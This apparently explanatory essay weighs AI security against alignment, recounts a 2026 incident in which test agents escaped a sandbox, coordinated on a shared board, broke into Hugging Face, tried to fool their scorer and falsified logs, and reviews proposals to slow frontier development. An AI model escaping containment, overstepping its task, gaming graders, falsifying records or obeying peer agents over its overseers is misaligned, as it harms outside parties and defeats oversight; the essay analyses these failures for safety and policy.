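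### Safeguards may fail against systems that understand them

A more pessimistic argument accepts that security is useful now and denies that it will be enough later:

1. A safeguard stops an AI system only if the system cannot get past it or does not try.
2. More capable systems will understand their safeguards better and find more ways past them.
3. At some level of capability, safety will therefore depend mostly on whether the system tries.

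Suppose agents carry out N tasks, attempt something forbidden in a share a of them, and get past the safeguards in a share b of those attempts. The number of incidents is then:

incidents = N × a × b

Alignment lowers the rate at which a model attempts forbidden actions, and security lowers the share of those attempts that get past the safeguards. If a model performs 10 million tasks, attempts a forbidden action in one of every 10,000, and gets past the safeguards in one of every 1,000 attempts, the developer should expect one incident. If a more capable model makes attempts at the same rate but gets past the same safeguards one time in ten, the developer should expect 100 incidents. Alignment work that cut attempts to one in a million tasks would bring the expected number back to one.

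Defenders would object that b need not rise. They can use equally capable models to find weaknesses first, and some controls, such as a bank's payment limit, don't depend on outwitting anyone. A computer with no network connection is also much harder to escape from than one with a carefully guarded connection.

But the safest controls also make an agent less useful. An agent that writes software needs to fetch other software, and each service that supplies it is a possible way out. Tests can also misestimate b. A tester usually counts how often a safeguard stops a set of attempts, including clumsy ones. A system that understands the safeguard could wait for a good opportunity, so its attempts would succeed more often than the test predicts. Security can therefore give developers more time and reduce the number of incidents, but a developer that relies on it alone has to keep containing each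 new model.

### An obedient model also obeys criminals

Security and alignment can also conflict. An aligned model pursues what its developers and users intend, but some users intend harm, and anyone who steals a model becomes its user. Making a model better at following instructions can therefore make it more dangerous if it is misused or stolen.

When a user's request conflicts with the developer's intentions, the usual answer is that the developer's intentions should come first. A developer wants its model to refuse to help with weapons, so a model that refuses a user's request for one is aligned with the developer. This resolves the conflict for ordinary customers, but it makes the model's behavior depend on who controls the developer's systems. A thief or a corrupt employee with access to the weights can retrain the model to accept different orders. Protecting the developer therefore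 becomes more important as models get better at following their developer's intentions.

A developer could train the model to refuse anything harmful, whoever asks. But a model that overrides people when it judges them wrong might also resist someone who has a good reason to correct it or switch it off. A sensible compromise is to let models refuse to act but not resist correction. Such a model also wouldn't resist changes made by someone who stole it, so the compromise works only if the model is protected from theft.

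### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

All four arguments apply to the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be sealed from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the activity to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the research model was comparable in scale to Sol, so greater scale does not explain what it did.

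The trouble started two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began to leave each other notes on an internal service that supplies software | – |
| 26 May | Used the service to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team noticed notes and unauthorised internet access |
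| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Received an alert, investigated, and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found, and restarted cyber evaluations |
| 8–9 July | Set up new ways to exchange notes and reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's research systems | Received an alert, found the link to Hugging Face, and began containment |

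Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, and three days later found evidence that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments.

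### Two accounts of the motive

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation, that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

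METR instead thinks the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check their records and reject any answer obtained improperly. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 mainly sought information about the scorer or access to it, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or the records of other attempts.

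OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so they did not need the attack even to cheat.

The two accounts overlap, since many agents expressed both motives. The 60 and 30 are also rough, because METR had another AI model classify the motives and did not have time to check the results carefully. The difference still matters for prevention. If agents wanted answers, developers could hide the answers better. If they wanted to deceive the scorer, they were trying to defeat the means by which people judge their work, and hiding the answers would not change that.

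Impossible tasks made this much more likely. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and METR notes that many of the tasks cannot be done in the required way. These 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

### Failures of security and failures of alignment

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reports. One simple way to separate the two is to say that security failed if better barriers would have stopped even a hostile agent, and alignment failed if a well-behaved agent would not have used the gap.

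OpenAI's security failed in several clear ways. Agents that it meant to isolate from each other all used the same service and shared a credential for it. OpenAI also did not yet monitor the written reasoning of every agent that used tools. Its failure to prevent the agents from exploiting previously unknown flaws is more excusable, but there were warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. The June alert came two weeks before the attack, but staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation. When evaluations restarted in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents had been communicating or why it mattered.

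The agents' behaviour also showed clear alignment failures. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, so the others' behaviour was not inevitable.

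Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received full credit for the copy. OpenAI's review found that cheating, and probing of the surrounding computer systems, became more common during training runs that led to the research model.

The security failures also helped cause the alignment failures. OpenAI trained the research model while agents had accidental access to the message board and the internet. A leak in a training environment can let an agent out, and if agents score better by using the leak, training also teaches them to look for others. This connection is easy to miss if one team is responsible for security and another for the model's values.

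OpenAI attributes the breach to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. These factors are not rare individually, though the combination may be. OpenAI's own review found them in training, and METR notes reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents. Security certainly failed in the three break-ins by Anthropic's models, while the case for an alignment failure depends on whether the models realised that their targets were real.

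Outsiders know more about what the agents did than about why training led them to do it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. In this case, OpenAI and METR agreed to leave both questions out of METR's investigation, so the explanation of how training produced the behaviour still rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

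### The four arguments after the breach

The breach strongly supports the argument that security work carries over. Nearly all of OpenAI's repairs, from stronger isolation to faster shutdown, would also help against a human intruder or a much more capable model. But OpenAI already had an alert in June and lacked staff who understood it. This supports the view that experience carries over better than tools, provided companies record it and use it to train people.

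There is less evidence that security and alignment compete for resources. Before the breach, OpenAI's products had protections that its research environment lacked, as one would expect if companies spend more on protecting what customers use. However, OpenAI had a technical reason to switch off the cyber safeguards for a capability test. After the breach, it expanded both security and alignment work and paused some training, so the immediate setback was largely to the development of new models. Computing power may become a tighter constraint. METR's short investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of free credits.

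OpenAI repaired the compromised service on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found another flaw in it. This sequence best supports the argument that safeguards will eventually fail, because ordinary patching cannot keep up with that pace for long. OpenAI now warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

Even so, many safeguards were off during the breach, so it does not show that safeguards have reached their limit. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran the same test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and the models' tendency to compromise other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This reduces *a* in the formula above by the same factor without retraining the model. Another model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the records OpenAI tested. OpenAI designed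 this testing when it already knew what had gone wrong, so the results may overstate how well the safeguards work.

Monitoring is the hardest safeguard to judge. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it received. These were all small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. The agents did not seem to try to disguise their written reasoning, which was often frank about deceiving the scorer, so a monitor that read it would have detected the deception easily. But OpenAI has since found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so the same safeguard may be less effective with later models.

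Obedience conflicted with security in an unexpected way, because the agents readily took orders from each other even though no malicious user had told them to attack anyone. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and one of these agents reasoned, "We should obey collective." METR thinks the agents may have treated each other's requests as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork could explain this.

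Cooperation also occasionally prevented harm. When an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. But a criminal who could post on such a board might also be able to direct the agents, much as an attacker does with a planted email. OpenAI now plans to train agents to resist messages from sources they cannot verify. If that works, the agents will be better aligned with the people they work for, and it should also be harder to steal money through a bank's refund agent.

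## Slowing development so that safeguards can catch up

Training agents to resist messages they cannot verify takes time, and so do most of the repairs that OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach. Developers and governments can try to do this work faster, or they can let capabilities grow more slowly while they do it. In the notation above, slowing down lengthens d instead of shortening L.

### Four ways to slow down

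Around the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down, which is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

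Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want. People use the word for at least four measures. A pause stops work already under way until somebody decides to resume it. A delay postpones the start of one project. A waiting period follows each new generation of models. A conditional limit has no end date and keeps developers below a certain level of capability until their safeguards are good enough to go beyond it.

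These measures affect the ratio C/S differently. With a doubling time of four months and a lag of five months, capability is 2.4 times what safeguards can handle. If work on safeguards continues for six weeks while capability stands still, the ratio falls to 1.9. But a single pause or delay does this only once, and for a law that takes two years, the ratio would still reach about 50 instead of 64. A waiting period lengthens the doubling time, d. If each generation doubles capability in four months and all progress then stops for 60 days, a doubling takes six months and the ratio for the same law reaches 16. A conditional limit caps the ratio, however long the safeguards take.

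### The case for slowing

The best-known argument for slowing comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It needs four premises:

1. Safeguards take calendar time as well as money.
2. Models may become much more dangerous soon.
3. Slowing capability work postpones that moment.
4. Developers and governments will use the extra time well.

Of the reasons to slow development, the need for calendar time is the easiest to defend. A bigger budget does not shorten a study in which people have to use a model for several weeks, and alignment researchers cannot study a kind of misbehaviour before some model shows it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares aligning them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

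Developers could use this reasoning as an excuse to keep putting off the slowdown, because next year's models may be more informative still. The best answer is that nobody will know in advance which year is the last safe one.

It is far less certain how soon models will become much more dangerous. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within a similar period and is calling for a pause.

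Such forecasts can depend on one assumption. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models when AI will outperform top human experts. The date is February 2029 if AI gets better only slowly at judging whether a research result will be useful in practice, and June 2027 if this judgement improves as fast as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes. This 20-month gap is far longer than any delay a company has announced, which is a good reason to tie a slowdown to what AI systems can do rather than to a forecast.

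### When waiting pays

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a similar choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology speeds up growth in the sectors that adopt it, but it may also cause a disaster, after which some of those sectors could not return to the old technology. Society learns about the risk over time, so the best policy is usually to adopt the technology gradually at first and then faster if no disaster occurs. If the damage would be large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Unregulated companies adopt it too fast when other people bear part of the damage.

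A much simpler calculation shows what drives this result. Let c be the benefits lost by waiting, q the probability that the technology is dangerous, s the probability that waiting reveals the danger in time, and H the harm that nobody could undo. Waiting pays when:

q × s × H > c

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the irreversible harm would be 30 times the loss from waiting. If waiting has a 50% chance of revealing the danger, it prevents harm equal to 1.5 times that loss on average. If the chance is only 20%, the figure falls to 0.6 and waiting isn't worthwhile. Waiting also isn't worthwhile if people could reverse most of the harm later, as a bank can reverse a mistaken refund.

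The value of slowing development depends on what people do in the meantime. OpenAI discovered the worst behavior of its long-running model only because staff were using it, and it would have learned very little from a model that nobody ran. Slow, closely watched use can therefore be better than no use.

Acemoglu and Lensman analyze adoption, whereas Amodei wants to slow development. The two overlap inside an AI company, because researchers who use a new model to help build its successor are adopting one model while developing another. A waiting period between generations also delays adoption by the new model's first user, the company that built it.

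### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company faced a "real competitive cost" and did not know whether other developers were working to comparable standards. Infocom relays a late-November TechCrunch report that links the pause to several incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot and users' images leaked. TechCrunch had asked OpenAI whether the pause was continuing.

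By early December people were using GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. The pause therefore didn't keep OpenAI from the frontier for long, though outsiders cannot tell how much of the model's training took place before the pause.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which it learns from large datasets, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on separate computers with tightly restricted access. These steps are some evidence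 that Anthropic is using the delay to improve its safeguards, although the results will matter more than the number of staff moved.

According to The National, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). The model can still do safety and security research during the wait if Anthropic has found it safe for internal use.

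### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would buy

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for AI legislation:

1. Developers would have to assess risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and authorities could block a model that poses unacceptable risks.
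3. Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend this period.
5. Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards do not meet the standard for its capabilities.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

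If capabilities double every four months and a delay stops all progress, the forgone growth is easy to calculate:

| Delay | Capability without the delay, relative to capability with it |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times |
| Six weeks | 1.3 times |
| 60 days | 1.4 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times |

These figures are upper limits for a single delay, because some progress continues during it. For example, if Anthropic's smaller-scale research keeps up half the usual pace, its six-week delay forgoes only a 1.13-fold gain. Researchers would also lose rather little during Amodei's proposed wait, because they could still use the previous model. At a four-month doubling time, a model 60 days older has 71% of the newer one's time horizon.

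*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait after each new AI model postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months after each model, and the two results suggest that each additional day of waiting adds less delay. These estimates are at least as uncertain as the underlying forecast, but the mechanism is convincing.

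A developer could also weaken the rule by improving its models in small steps. Four upgrades that each raise capability by 20% would together double it, even if none were large enough to count as significant.

Delaying a release does even less to slow development. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is withholding some newer models from general release until it can detect misuse better. This protects the public from misuse but does not delay the next generation of models if Anthropic's researchers already have the withheld ones.

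The proposed wait is more valuable as time for testing. AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, which would fit into 60 days but not 14. With 60 days, evaluators could examine a model before it influenced its successor, provided they had access from the first day.

### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

OpenAI published its proposal for shared capability thresholds on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The company also wants limits on how far AI can surpass people, because people might be unable to control a system they could not understand, even if it were perfectly aligned. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the thresholds to Jakub Pachocki's 22 November essay, which called for developers to agree in advance on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

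Such a rule can adjust to evidence, unlike a delay of a fixed number of days. Developers lose no time if monitoring improves quickly, but they stay at their current level of capability until it does improve. The rule works only if the measure of capability is sound, and OpenAI wants to rely largely on perplexity.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower values are better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

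Comparing companies is difficult partly because their models divide text into different pieces. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with −ln(p) adding up to 3,000 for each. A model that divides the document into 1,000 pieces has a perplexity of e³, or about 20, while one that divides it into 1,500 has a perplexity of e², or about 7. Evaluators could correct this by averaging over characters rather than pieces. They could also keep the test texts secret so that developers cannot train on them.

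Changing the units of a threshold doesn't help with what a model gains after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can turn a good predictor of text into a persistent agent without making it predict text any better. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so both might well have fallen on the same side of a perplexity threshold. The other evaluations in OpenAI's proposal would have to detect the behaviour that caused the most trouble in 2026.

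### Losing to China

President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to Infocom. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines this objection and puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones by release date. It suggests that the true gap is about two months longer because American companies keep models internal before releasing them.

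China would be further behind if it could not learn from American models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. An American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

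In the worst case, China would not slow at all. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock attribute to a 60-day wait would then cut a seven-month lead to an uncomfortable three months. The delay of a year or two that Amodei hopes for would put China ahead. He wants to protect the lead by tightening export controls on chips and banning remote access from China to data centres.

Preventing distillation would strengthen one argument for slowing American AI development and weaken another. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its countermeasures have cut the data that distillers obtain by 90–99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow and leave more room for caution, but an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

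In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. The AI Futures Project therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If the talks failed, it would have the United States resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

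### Incumbents, bans and sceptics

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports Brivael Le Pogam's objection that rules only a firm with many lawyers can follow would protect the companies that helped write them. Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, also asks who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. Audits and licences may well deter newcomers. A waiting period is less likely to protect the leader, which must hold back its best model while others catch up. The concern about officials is stronger, since the American government has already restricted Anthropic's models for 18 days without publishing the tests behind its decision.

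Anthropic's motives are also open to question. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) says it would be "pretty convenient" for a company with billions in revenue if its competitors stopped developing. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported contained none of the essay's proposals. These criticisms are a good reason to watch what Anthropic lobbies for next, but they do not show that the proposals are wrong.

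Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced development until federal rules exist. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) wants companies to stop even if their competitors continue. He compares Amodei's plan to driving a little more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

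Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. This is plausible for the waiting period. If AI assistance cut the doubling time from four months to two, a 60-day wait after each doubling would at best restore the old pace. But Amodei's capability standards could stop a model altogether, so their strictness matters more than the length of the wait.

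Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project also object to the standards. They argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous development with official backing. This is persuasive when models score near the maximum on the tests and recognise that they are being tested. A ban would avoid these repeated judgements, but legislators would still have to define superintelligence in a way that someone could measure before a company built it. A ban in one country would also leave other countries free to continue.

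Some researchers see no need to slow down. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who expects AI to keep progressing but sees no sign of a dramatic turning point, and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who calls talk of recursive self-improvement a "hype train". They may be right about self-improvement, in which case a rule designed mainly to prevent it would burden developers for little benefit. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to improve themselves, so the case for pausing dangerous training after a containment failure does not depend on whether recursive self-improvement is likely.

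### Checking that a company has slowed down

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could verify its delay. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see training begin. The best public evidence is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The company therefore probably postponed something, but the disclosure does not show how much progress it gave up.

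Large training runs are the easiest activity to check, because they occupy many chips for weeks. An embedded evaluator with access to records of how computers are allocated could confirm when a run started and look for the same work under another name. METR's team at Anthropic is in a fairly good position to do this. At OpenAI, none of the four outside assessors is assigned to check whether the company keeps its commitments.

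A waiting period is harder to verify because it permits some uses of a model and forbids others. OpenAI's Control Room already checks whether each research job has permission to use a model, and similar software could refuse any capability research with a model less than 60 days old. But researchers would still have to label their jobs honestly, and some work, such as improving training data, can serve both safety and capability. Evaluators could read a random sample of the jobs labelled as safety work. If 1% of those jobs had the wrong label, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled job, though evaluators would have to recognise it.

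A conditional limit requires someone to verify both capabilities and safeguards. Measuring perplexity on a secret text is fairly easy, but deciding whether safeguards are sufficient involves all the difficulties of a safety case.

Verification is hardest between countries. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's experts employee-like access to its best AI laboratory, since they could use that access to steal model weights. The two governments might instead agree to count chips and monitor the power use of large data centres. They could then detect the largest forbidden training runs, but probably not improvements in how a company uses its existing models.
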